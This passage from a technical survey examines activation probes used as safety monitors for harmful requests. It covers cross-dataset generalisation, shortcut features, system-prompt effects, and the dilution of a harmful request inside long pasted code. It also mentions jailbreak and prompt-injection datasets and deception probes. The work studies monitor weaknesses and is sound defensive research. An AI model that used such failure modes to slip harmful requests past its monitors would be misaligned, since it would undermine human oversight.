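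Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments don't establish this, because every classifier was trained on harmful requests from one source and benign requests from another, and no benign examples were deliberately matched to the phrasing of the harmful ones. Changing the layer or classifier is unlikely to fix that, but changing the data might. The models can distinguish harmful requests from benign ones when prompted to. When asked directly whether requests were harmful, three of the models classified between 96.5% and 100% correctly on each of AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly.

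### What accuracy at a fixed threshold can show

The low accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench could come from an offset in all the scores, a loss of separation between harmful and benign scores, or both. In the toy example, the probe caught 9% of harmful requests in the benign source's format, and its AUC fell to 0.736. It would also catch 9% if a new dataset lowered every score by 16 but left the harmful and benign means 20 apart, which would be a pure offset. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed boundary and no AUC, so we can't tell these cases apart from their figures for a single dataset.

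In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests. For example, the Gemma-3-27B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 20.8% of Dolly and 16.5% of HarmBench. A threshold low enough for this probe to catch most of HarmBench would probably also flag a large share of Dolly, so one new threshold for all traffic is unlikely to work.

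Separate thresholds might still work, because Dolly and HarmBench differ in style as well as in harm. Testing this requires harmful and harmless requests in the same style, which the original requests and their cleaned versions provide. The probes flagged nearly all the original requests and 63% to 92% of the cleaned ones. Removing the harm therefore changed some classifications, and a higher threshold might have separated the two groups better. An AUC for original requests against their cleaned versions would show how much better, without further runs of the language models.

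### Testing on datasets the probe has never seen

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out protocol (LODO) measures how much ordinary five-fold cross-validation overstates performance. Cross-validation splits the examples at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset an example came from. LODO removes that advantage by keeping the whole test dataset out of training. Fomin then pools the scores from all the held-out datasets and calculates a single AUC.

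He applied both protocols to four models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he merged for LODO.

| Model | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation gave almost no sign of which model's probe would do worst on new data. The test sets published alongside the datasets didn't help either, because they come from the same sources. The Llama probe scored an AUC of 0.997 on them.

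David and colleagues found a similar drop on the same Llama model with 29 datasets and five probe designs. Their single-position probe had an AUC of 0.998 under cross-validation, while the five designs had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. Some of the designs pool over many tokens, so pooling alone does not eliminate the drop.

These AUCs also mix the two kinds of damage. Pooling the scores compares malicious prompts from one dataset with benign prompts from another, so an offset between datasets lowers the pooled AUC even when the probe separates the classes well within each dataset. Six of Fomin's datasets contain both classes, so AUC can be computed within each of them, where offsets between datasets have no effect. Llama's AUC under LODO within these six ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, which shows that separation was poor on some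 datasets.

The clearest case is Jayavibhav, a dataset in which about half the prompts are benign and the rest are jailbreaks or attempts to hijack the model's instructions. The probe was 94.5% accurate on its official test split when training had included other examples from the dataset, and 69.1% accurate under LODO. Choosing the best threshold for Jayavibhav raised F1 by less than one point, so a new threshold could not have repaired most of that drop. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. On Deepset, another dataset, the best threshold raised F1 by eight points, which suggests that an offset caused part of the error there. F1 on BIPIA rose by 17 points, but 95% of its prompts are malicious, so flagging almost everything gives a high F1 whatever the probe has learned.

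### Dataset identity and shortcut features

A probe can use the source of an example as a shortcut only if the activations encode that source. Fomin trained a classifier on Llama's last-layer activations to predict which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time, against a baseline of 5.6%. Since 11 of the 17 merged datasets contain only one class, a probe that can identify one of those 11 can label its examples correctly from the source alone.

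But the datasets also differ in topic and type of attack, and a good probe may need that information. High accuracy at identifying datasets therefore doesn't show that layout distinguishes them, or that the harm probe uses the features that do. Fomin has some evidence that the probe uses such features. The 16 directions in activation space that best predict the dataset contained 9.2% of the norm of the malicious-prompt probe's weights, compared with 0.4% for random directions, although most of the probe's weight lies elsewhere.

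He also looked for individual shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, he compared its weight in the full probe with its weight when each dataset was left out of training, and took the smallest ratio:

retention = smallest value of (weight without one dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 10 in the full probe and 2 in the probe trained without Mosscap, its retention is at most 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama counted as shortcuts, as did 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

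Removing the 14 features from Llama's probe barely changed its mean AUC on datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He attributes the small change to other features carrying the same information. That is plausible, but the result could also mean that these features matter little.

The gap may also come partly from content. Leaving out a dataset removes its topics and methods of attack as well as its layout. The probe caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when Fomin left the datasets out one at a time, but only 44.6% when he left them out together. A probe might need examples of direct harmful requests for reasons unrelated to format. LODO measures how much performance drops on a new source, but it can't separate the effect of format from that of content. Standard methods for removing differences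 between datasets did not close the gap.

### A probe that transferred to real conversations

Probes can transfer better, at least for a related concept. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect *high-stakes* interactions, where the text suggests that the model's outputs or actions could have serious consequences. These are not harm probes, because a request for medical advice can be high-stakes without being harmful.

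GPT-4o wrote all of the roughly 8,000 training examples. It first described pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same domain and with the same kinds of people. It then wrote a message for each situation in a specified tone, language, length and style, following instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible. The messages are in four languages and run from about 20 to 200 words. Some are questions or instructions to a model, and others are third-person statements. Because both messages in a pair follow the same specification, these features should be weak predictors of the label.

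The researchers filtered out examples that depended too obviously on words such as "minor" or "trivial", but a word-count classifier was still 88.9% accurate on the training data. On outside datasets, it did far worse than the activation probe, so the probe had evidently learned something that transfers better than word counts.

The best probe on the development data uses learned weights to pool over the whole conversation. Its AUC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic data and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets. The training examples averaged 99 tokens, had a single turn and did not cover tool use, so some of the outside datasets were very different from them.

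| Dataset | Contents | Turns | Mean tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | Several | 276 | AUC 0.95 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | One | 23 | AUC 0.90, better than most language-model monitors |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | One | 785 | In line with the monitors |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | Several | 328 | In line with the monitors |
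| Mental Health | Social media posts | One | 170 | Worse than almost all the monitors |
| ToolACE | Conversations with tool use | Several | 804 | In line with the monitors, but many missed cases |

ToolACE is the only one of the six datasets with tool use, and the only one for which McKenzie and colleagues mention system prompts. They attribute many of the cases the probe missed to stakes that depend on where the system is deployed. Quoting a stock price is routine in most settings, but may be high-stakes when an agent provides live trading information for a financial company. The unfamiliar format could also have caused some of the misses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Good results on HH-RLHF and MT Samples show that the probe can handle earlier turns and long text, but not that it can handle an operator's system prompt.

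### Variety of data or choice of concept

Part of the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results comes from the choice of metric. McKenzie and colleagues calculate the AUC within each dataset, so an offset in scores between datasets can't lower it. Their probe's scores were poorly calibrated, to a degree that varied between datasets, and mostly underestimated the stakes. A fixed threshold like Wang and colleagues' could have made the same probe look much worse.

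The contrast with Fomin is also small on mean AUC, a more comparable metric. McKenzie and colleagues report 0.887 for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin's sparse-autoencoder probes on that model averaged 0.867 or 0.904 on unseen datasets with both classes, depending on the token they read. The concepts and test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no clear advantage for the varied synthetic data. At 1% FPR, the best probe on the 70-billion-parameter model caught only 43% of high-stakes interactions, too few for it to be the only monitor.

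The choice of concept probably helped as well. Stakes often depend on the topic, such as medicine or money, and signs of the topic usually appear throughout a conversation. Harm can depend on one or two words, as in Wu and Wei's pairs. Individual words could mislead the high-stakes probe too. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Its score could also fall when a high-stakes request followed an innocuous one, as in a prompt that asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

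Examples from the deployment setting improved the probe. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that the mean AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples from the target dataset, and to more than 0.97 with 256. Changing the threshold doesn't affect AUC, so the added examples must have helped the probe separate the two classes. Some of the improvement may come from cues specific to those datasets, because the test examples came from the same sources. These cues could still help an operator as long as they keep predicting the label in live traffic.

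Separating the effect of varied data from that of the concept would require training a harm probe and a high-stakes probe on equally varied pairs and testing both on the same outside datasets. Wu and Wei have suitable pairs for harm, but the results described here come from testing each probe on new examples from its own dataset. It is therefore still unknown whether paired data helps a harm probe transfer to unfamiliar formats.

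## Operator system prompts

A system prompt comes before the request, so attention can carry its content to every position where a probe might read. Moving the reading position therefore can't fully avoid the prompt's influence.

The same system prompt can also affect requests differently. How much a token attends to each earlier word depends on both the token and the word, so "ransomware" may attend strongly to an instruction about hacking while "flour" barely attends to it. The change in activation, d, has a part that is the same for all requests, which only offsets the scores, and a part that varies between requests, which can reduce the separation between harmful and harmless ones.

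### Four kinds of system prompt

| Kind | Example | Should the verdict on a request change? |
|---|---|---|
| House style | Answer in bullet points | No |
| Persona | You are a grumpy old man who hates technology | Almost never |
| Safety instruction | Refuse anything related to violence or hacking | No |
| Statement about users | Our users are hospital pharmacists | Sometimes |

House style affects how the answer looks, so any effect on the harm score is an error. A persona's effect on the score is nearly always an error too, since instructions for making a bomb are as dangerous from a grumpy persona as from a polite one.

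Safety instructions are easier to get wrong. They change which requests the assistant should answer, but they don't make a benign request harmful. A question about how firewalls work is still benign when the operator has banned all talk of hacking. An operator who wants to block the whole topic needs a topic filter trained on labels for that topic.

A system prompt's description of its users can change the verdict on a request. A question about which drug combinations are fatal is routine from a hospital pharmacist but worrying from someone using a crisis helpline. The operator writes this description before any user arrives, so users can't tailor it to a request the way they can tailor a claim in their own message. But it may still be false or out of date.

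### Changing only the date

A brief search found no published study that tested a harm probe on the same requests while varying the house style, persona, safety instructions or user statements. The closest experiment changes only the date in the system prompt.

In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to flag harmful and jailbreak prompts. This model's template inserts the current date into the system block, so the system prompt changes every day even if the operator never edits it. The probes read the last token of the input. The researchers trained them on prompts dated 26 April 2026, set the thresholds to flag 1% of benign validation prompts with that date, and re-scored 2,556 held-out prompts under 25 other dates. The table gives results for the linear probes, averaged over layers 15 to 28.

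| Date in the system prompt | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026, as in training | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Nine other dates in 2024–2026 | 0.8–1.3% | 1.4–2.6% |
| The eight dates in 2024–2026 that most change the model's output | 0.55–0.60% | 3.7–4.4% |
| Four random dates outside 2024–2026 | 1.6–2.8% | 1.0–1.2% |
| 25 February 1941 | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| 28 September 1963 | 11.6% | 0.5% |

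The eight dates in the third row fall in mid-December and mid-January. An operator who set the threshold in April could therefore see the share of missed harmful requests rise by half or more in January without changing anything. At most 0.3% of jailbreak prompts were missed at any date.

When one error rate in the table rises, the other falls, as it would if the date shifted all scores together. A rough calculation supports this for the December and January dates. If harmful and benign scores follow bell curves of equal width, their means are about 4.3 standard deviations apart at these dates, as at the training date, so a new threshold would restore the original performance. For 1963 the distance falls to about 3.8, and a new threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts would catch about 93% of harmful ones, compared with 97.6% at the training date. These figures are approximate because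 the error rates are averages over 14 layers, and the date affected some layers more than others. At the worst layer, the probe flagged 35% of benign prompts with the 1963 date.

Some of the shift may reflect a greater tendency to refuse. The model refused 18% of harmless XSTest questions with the 1963 date and 22% with the 1941 date, compared with 6% with a 2026 date. Activations at the final token partly encode whether the model is about to refuse (see the section on chat templates). Zahran and colleagues did not test whether refusal explains the extra flags.

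Probes in the first half of the model were steadier, flagging on average between 0.6% and 1.3% of benign prompts at every date. The researchers chose this split after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be confirmed on another model before anyone uses it to choose a layer.

### A prompt can be easy to detect and still not affect the score

Beyond dates, which are only a few tokens long, researchers have measured activations under a wider range of system prompts, but they have not measured harm scores. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 general queries. They used 20 system prompts, including an empty one, covering minimal instructions, personas, safety, output format and subject expertise.

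They first tested whether a prompt's category could be predicted from the activations. For each query, they subtracted the activation without a system prompt from the activation with one, which gives d, and trained a linear classifier to predict the category from d. They used the 19 non-empty prompts and the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged 97.8% and was at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. If they split the examples at random, the prompts in the test set also appeared in training with other queries, so the classifier may have learned to identify the 19 individual prompts rather than the five categories.

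Their other measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how a query's token activations are arranged relative to one another with and without the system prompt. A value of 1 means the arrangement is the same. The table gives the share of layers where average CKA fell below 0.95, across the 14 smaller models.

| Kind of prompt | Share of layers noticeably rearranged |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
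| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject expertise | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal | 4.9% |

Length doesn't explain the difference, as the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8. The difference was even larger on Llama-3.1-70B, at 81.5% for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts. A prompt that told the model it had no restrictions affected almost the same layers as the prompts that told it to refuse.

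Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a safety instruction without reorganising their computation around it, but safety prompts could still change a harm probe's scores. CKA subtracts the average over tokens before comparing activations, so if a safety prompt added the same vector d to every token's activation, CKA would stay at exactly 1 while every harm score moved by w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector. CKA also ignores rotations, and a rotation can turn the difference between harmful and benign activations away from w.

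A prompt that a classifier can detect does not necessarily disturb the probe. The classifier can use any direction in activation space, but only the part of d along w changes the harm score. Suppose w has length 1, d has length 10, and benign scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a threshold that flags 1% of them without the prompt. If the angle between w and d is 80°, the prompt raises every score by 1.7, and the probe flags about 28% of benign requests.

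In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is usually within about a degree of perpendicular to w. A random d of length 10 would typically move the score by about 0.16, and an upward move of that size would raise the false positive rate only from 1% to about 1.5%. A house-style prompt might come close to this random case, but a prompt about harm or refusal probably would not, because its subject is related to what the probe measures.

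Persona prompts may produce a large d but have little effect on a probe, though the evidence is from a truth probe rather than a harm probe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts describing 15 historical figures and types, including Darwin, and read a truth probe at the end of statements in the user's turn. The model adopted the assigned identity in every check, yet its internal representation of truth changed little. In Usama and Chang's tests, persona prompts rearranged activations the most, so most of that rearrangement may lie outside the direction that encodes truth. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this is only suggestive.

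The change that did occur depended on the content. For all 15 personas, the truth scores of false statements fell less for statements the character would have believed than for those the character would not. Similarly, a persona might shift a harm probe's scores more for requests that suit the character than for others, and a new threshold could not fully correct that.

### Safety prompts and the direction of refusal

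The early evidence on safety prompts comes from Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024). In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, they studied eight chat models with 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and the first Mistral models, to find out whether safety prompts help a model recognise harmful requests or only make it refuse more often.

They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with the same verbs and similar lengths, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They then compared the last token's activation at the top layer without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. Harmful and harmless questions were already largely separable without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. The safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards activations associated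 with refusal.

Llama 2's official safety prompt cut Orca 2's rate of answering harmful questions from 54% to 2%, but raised Llama 2's rate of refusing harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

This suggests that a safety prompt mainly adds an offset to the score of a harm probe at the final token, and that the offset is upward if w has a component along the refusal direction. However, the result comes from older models, and Zheng and colleagues judged separation from two-dimensional plots, which could hide a loss of separation large enough to matter at a 1% false positive rate.

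Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. This suggests that a safety prompt that moves activations along the refusal direction should change the score of a probe at the final template token more than the score of a probe at the last word of the request. Testing this would take one model, one safety prompt and a probe at each position.

Text before a request can also move harmful and harmless requests in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues replaced the words of a safety prompt with trainable vectors, which they optimised to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests fell from 10.3% with the ordinary Llama 2 prompt to 1.4% with the optimised version. An operator's written prompt is unlikely to do this by accident, but the result means we can't assume that a system prompt shifts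 all requests by the same amount.

### When the prompt's wording defines the probe

Two other studies report very large effects of prompt wording, but both vary the prompts used to build the probe, not the operator's prompt at deployment.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B. In each training example, the model's reply is a fixed factual statement, and the system prompt instructs the model to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish which of the two instructions came before the reply. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

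These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the researchers tried only three layers on Gemma. Still, the wording had a large effect. On a dataset where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows, the default pair gave an AUC of 0.374, worse than chance, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697.

In this method the system prompt supplies the label, so it largely determines what w represents, whereas a harm probe gets its labels from the requests. The 70.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how far an operator's prompt would move the scores of a trained harm probe.

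*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much probe directions for evaluation awareness differ across prompt wordings. Each direction is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind and put the same task text in all of them. Pairing each test wording with each ordinary one gave 36 directions for each of ten small models.

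Two directions built from the same pair of wordings on different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. With different pairs of wordings the cosine was 0.3749, so a probe built from one pair would register about 37% of a change along the direction built from another. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings.

If system prompts correlate with the label in a harm probe's training data, as they do in Fomin's benchmark, the probe may learn to respond partly to the specific wording of those prompts. An operator's prompt with similar wording could then raise scores more than one worded differently.

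### A network scan under two operators

Suppose a user asks assistants deployed by two different operators, "Write a script that scans this address range and lists every machine with an unpatched service." One operator's system prompt describes a cooking assistant. The other operator is a security firm, and its system prompt states that users are employees who test client networks under written contracts.

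The cooking prompt contains no information about who owns the network. The request is off topic, and the operator may want the assistant to decline it, but it is no more harmful than it would be with no system prompt. The security firm's prompt makes a legitimate purpose much more likely, so the score should fall.

Comparing the two raw scores isn't enough to show whether the probe got this right. In the invented example below, requests that score above 0 under the cooking prompt are flagged.

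| Request | Score under the cooking prompt | Score under the security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Convert two cups of flour to grams | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Write ransomware to lock a hospital's computers | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Scan the address range | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The security prompt raises the scan request's score by 0.4 and the other two scores by 1.0. The verdicts on those two requests shouldn't change. Relative to them, the scan request's score falls by 0.6, which is the right direction, even though it rises in absolute terms. With a threshold of 0 for both operators, the probe flags the scan request under both. With a threshold of 1 for the security firm, it still flags the ransomware request there but not the scan request.

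Real probes may not make this distinction so well. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic. On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Even with a new threshold chosen on similar pairs, the error rate averaged across the two classes was 23% to 33%. Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

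Schwarz's probes detected some of the difference, scoring the harmful request higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models he tested this way, so the activations contain the information needed to make it. But he used bare requests, in which the words that separate harmful from legitimate are in the request. With the scan, those words are in the system prompt, and the probe can respond to them only as far as attention carries information about them to the position it reads. The security firm's prompt may also mention exploits and malware, which could raise the score.

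### The experiment that would settle it

A crossed experiment would score every request under every system prompt, with the probe's weights held fixed. The score of request r under prompt p can then be split into four parts:

s(r, p) = a(r) + o(p) + y(r) g(p) + e(r, p)

Here a(r) is the request's score with no system prompt, and y(r) is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one. The offset o(p) is the average change in the benign requests' scores, and g(p) is the average change in the harmful requests' scores minus o(p). The remainder, e(r, p), is specific to the pairing of request and prompt. A new threshold can correct for o(p), but not for a negative g(p) or widely scattered values of e(r, p).

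These estimates should use requests whose label is the same under every prompt. Requests like the network scan, whose label depends on the prompt, need a separate set in which people label each request together with the system prompt. The probe handles that set well if e(r, p) is negative when the prompt makes the request more benign and positive when the prompt makes it more harmful.

The experiment should include many wordings of each kind of prompt. In Noël's data, the reliability of comparisons between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.018 with one wording. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. He used a different kind of probe, but a harm-probe study with thousands of requests and one prompt of each kind could have the same weakness.

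The prompts should also vary in length, since those in Usama and Chang's study are only a sentence or two long and don't describe the users. Testing irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

The experiment would take a modest amount of compute. Ten wordings of each of the four kinds of system prompt, plus a condition with no system prompt, would need 41,000 runs for 1,000 requests. The model wouldn't have to generate replies, and each run would provide activations at every layer and reading position. For comparison, Zahran and colleagues re-scored about 64,000 combinations of prompt and date on their 3-billion-parameter model. Error rates should be reported separately for each system prompt, because an operator usually runs one at a time and an average over forty could hide one that doubles the share of harmful requests missed.

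## Pasted documents and code

A long paste can cause two opposite errors. The probe may miss a harmful request because a large benign paste outweighs it, or it may flag a benign request because the paste contains alarming text, such as a malware report to summarise, a threat to moderate or vulnerable code to fix. Fixing one error often worsens the other, so a test made up only of harmful requests in harmless pastes will favour probes that flag too much. Pastes can also contain instructions planted to hijack the model, which the next section covers.

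### Averages, maxima and long text

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 4, and the user pastes 1,980 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. A probe that averages over all the tokens gives the prompt a score of

(20 × 4 − 1,980 × 1) / 2,000 = −0.95

The average score is −0.95, so a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the request. If the request had been benign and its tokens had scored −1, like those of the pasted text, the average would have been −1. The harmful request therefore raises the average by only 0.05, whereas it would have raised it by 5 without the pasted text.

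A lower threshold helps only if all pastes have nearly the same average. If their averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the probe's AUC is 0.57, and it catches about 2% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging therefore reduces the separation between harmful and harmless requests.

A probe that takes the highest token score gives the same prompt a 4, however long the paste is. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each benign token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, then 18% of benign prompts with 2,000 tokens will cause a false alarm (1 − 0.9999^2,000). With 900,000 tokens, a false alarm is practically certain. Real token scores are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a context, so the true rate would usually be lower.

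Part of this error is an offset that grows with the number of tokens. If benign token scores follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages about 2.4 among 2,000 tokens and about 3.8 among 900,000. A threshold that rises with length can correct for this until the highest benign score gets close to the request's score of 4.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. If it gives each request token 100 times the weight of a pasted token, the weighted average is 1.51 with 1,980 pasted tokens, and the probe detects the request. With 900,000 pasted tokens, the average falls to −0.99, almost the same as for a benign prompt. Learned weights therefore let the probe handle longer pastes, but a long enough paste still dilutes the score.

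A compromise is to average the token scores over short windows and take the highest average. With ten-token windows, any window inside the harmful request still averages 4, while a window with one benign token at 5 and nine at −1 averages −0.4.

### Requests placed among code repositories

Kramár and colleagues tested all these kinds of pooling on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To make long benign prompts, they had Gemini recall GitHub repositories related to a coding question and put that code before or after the question. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

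The researchers trained the probes without long prompts, except where the table indicates otherwise. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The values in the table are percentages.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
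| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Highest ten-token window, with learned weights (the selected probe) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Sum of several maxima | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Attention in training, sum of maxima in use | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |

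The mean-pooled and attention probes missed most of the long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. (The paper also says that the attention probe flags too many long inputs, but these results show the opposite.) The probes that summed maxima, each taken with a different set of learned weights, flagged too many long benign prompts. The one with 20 maxima flagged 1.12% of short benign prompts but 82.14% of long ones.

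Training an attention probe on long prompts nearly eliminated the misses, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe performed almost as well without any long training data.

Language models that read the prompt as text can also miss requests in long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 6.06% of the long attacks. The smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41% of them, compared with 11.37% of the short attacks.

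Small differences in the table mean little, because the miss rates for long attacks may be based on only 231 prompts. The rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 231, except for the probe trained on long prompts. That probe's figures don't fit the same totals, so it may have had a different test set. But the paper's appendices list 1,718 long attacks in one place and 436 in another. If the total was 231, the selected probe missed seven attacks, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%.

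### Thresholds for long prompts

Because the thresholds were set on short prompts, it is unclear how much of the error on long prompts comes from an overall shift in scores. Kramár and colleagues do not report AUCs for the long prompts, which would help answer this because they do not depend on a threshold. However, an appendix repeats the experiment with false alarms on ordinary traffic counted fifty times as heavily as misses, which favours higher thresholds.

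The probe that used attention in training and maxima at inference flagged 3.82% of long benign prompts, down from 43.97%, and missed 2.16% of long attacks. But its miss rate on short attacks rose from 8.35% to 24.13%. Its scores seem to be offset by an amount that depends on prompt length, which an operator could correct with separate thresholds for short and long prompts.

The appendix doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error, and changing the weighting can change which run is kept. For one of the other designs, the share of long benign prompts flagged rose from 6.53% to 19.33%, which a higher threshold alone can't cause. Repeating the comparison with a single trained probe and a range of thresholds would isolate the threshold's effect.

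The mean-pooled probe missed all the long attacks at the higher threshold. Nobody has reported results for a lower threshold, but the toy calculation suggests that it would mostly add false alarms.

### Where the request sits, and what surrounds it

Kramár and colleagues do not break down their results by the request's position, although the three positions should affect a probe differently. When the request comes first, causal attention prevents the code after it from changing the request's activations. A probe that uses its highest-scoring window should then score the long prompt at least as high as the request alone, apart from the effect of windows that straddle the end of the request. So if the selected probe missed a request at the start of a prompt, it would probably have missed the request alone too.

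When the request comes last, the model has already processed hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, and any of them can affect the request's activations. A higher miss rate in that position would show that the code had changed how the model represents the request, in addition to any dilution from pooling. The combined miss rate is 3.03%, but the rate for one position could be much higher.

The probe might also have flagged the pasted code and been counted as catching the request. If the repositories in each attack were related to its request, as they were in the benign prompts, many of them probably contained security tools or exploit code. The selected probe did miss fewer long attacks than short ones, but the two sets contained different requests, and a maximum score has more chances to cross the threshold in a longer prompt anyway. Testing the probe on benign requests paired with the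 same repositories would show how much the code contributed.

The researchers built the long benign prompts from ordinary coding questions, so those prompts do not fill this gap. Among short prompts, the selected probe flagged 6.71% of benign cybersecurity requests, compared with 0.7% of ordinary benign prompts. The rate might be higher still for a security engineer who pastes a whole repository of exploit code, but the study did not test long prompts of that kind. It also did not test operator system prompts or tool output.

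Most pastes are far shorter than 900,000 tokens, and a method that fails at that length may work at 3,000 tokens. Dilution depends on the share of the text that is harmful, so averaging can work even on a long input if most of it is harmful.

### Alarming terms in benign text

Tsatsos found that alarming words can cause false alarms even in short questions, and a pasted document may contain hundreds of such words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in probes for chemical and biological weapons. These probes score a user's request together with the model's reply, which average about 3,000 tokens combined.

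Their chemistry results show how much scores depend on whether the benign text covers a related topic. They tested one set of harmful exchanges against several sets of benign text, using the same log-scale average of TPR as Cunningham and colleagues. Their best method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 87.63% when the benign set was randomly chosen user queries from outside chemistry, and 68.00% when it was harmless chemistry queries from the same collection of user conversations. The gap was 17 points on Qwen3-8B and 12 on Gemma-2-9B.

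Technical vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the same Llama probe scored 99.87% when the benign set was exam questions in chemistry, biology and physics. Exam questions look very different from requests for help with a weapon, so their format may have made them easy to classify as benign. A probe that scores well on exam questions could still flag a chemist's everyday messages.

He and colleagues attribute many false alarms to a few high-scoring tokens that dominate the decision. They started from the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens and, during training, gives the highest-scoring windows the most weight. They made two changes to the training:

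- The score for an exchange is the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, so benign training examples have to keep all eight low.
- For benign examples, a penalty applies when window scores vary widely, with more weight on the suspicious windows. This discourages sharp spikes.

The penalty excludes harmful examples because real evidence of harm can be scattered across an exchange. Including them tended to reduce performance.

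The table gives the same log-scale average, in percent, over two biological test sets.

| Model | Original training | Eight highest windows | Eight windows and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.35 | 78.83 | 82.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.87 | 77.72 | 80.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.53 | 82.87 | 84.62 |

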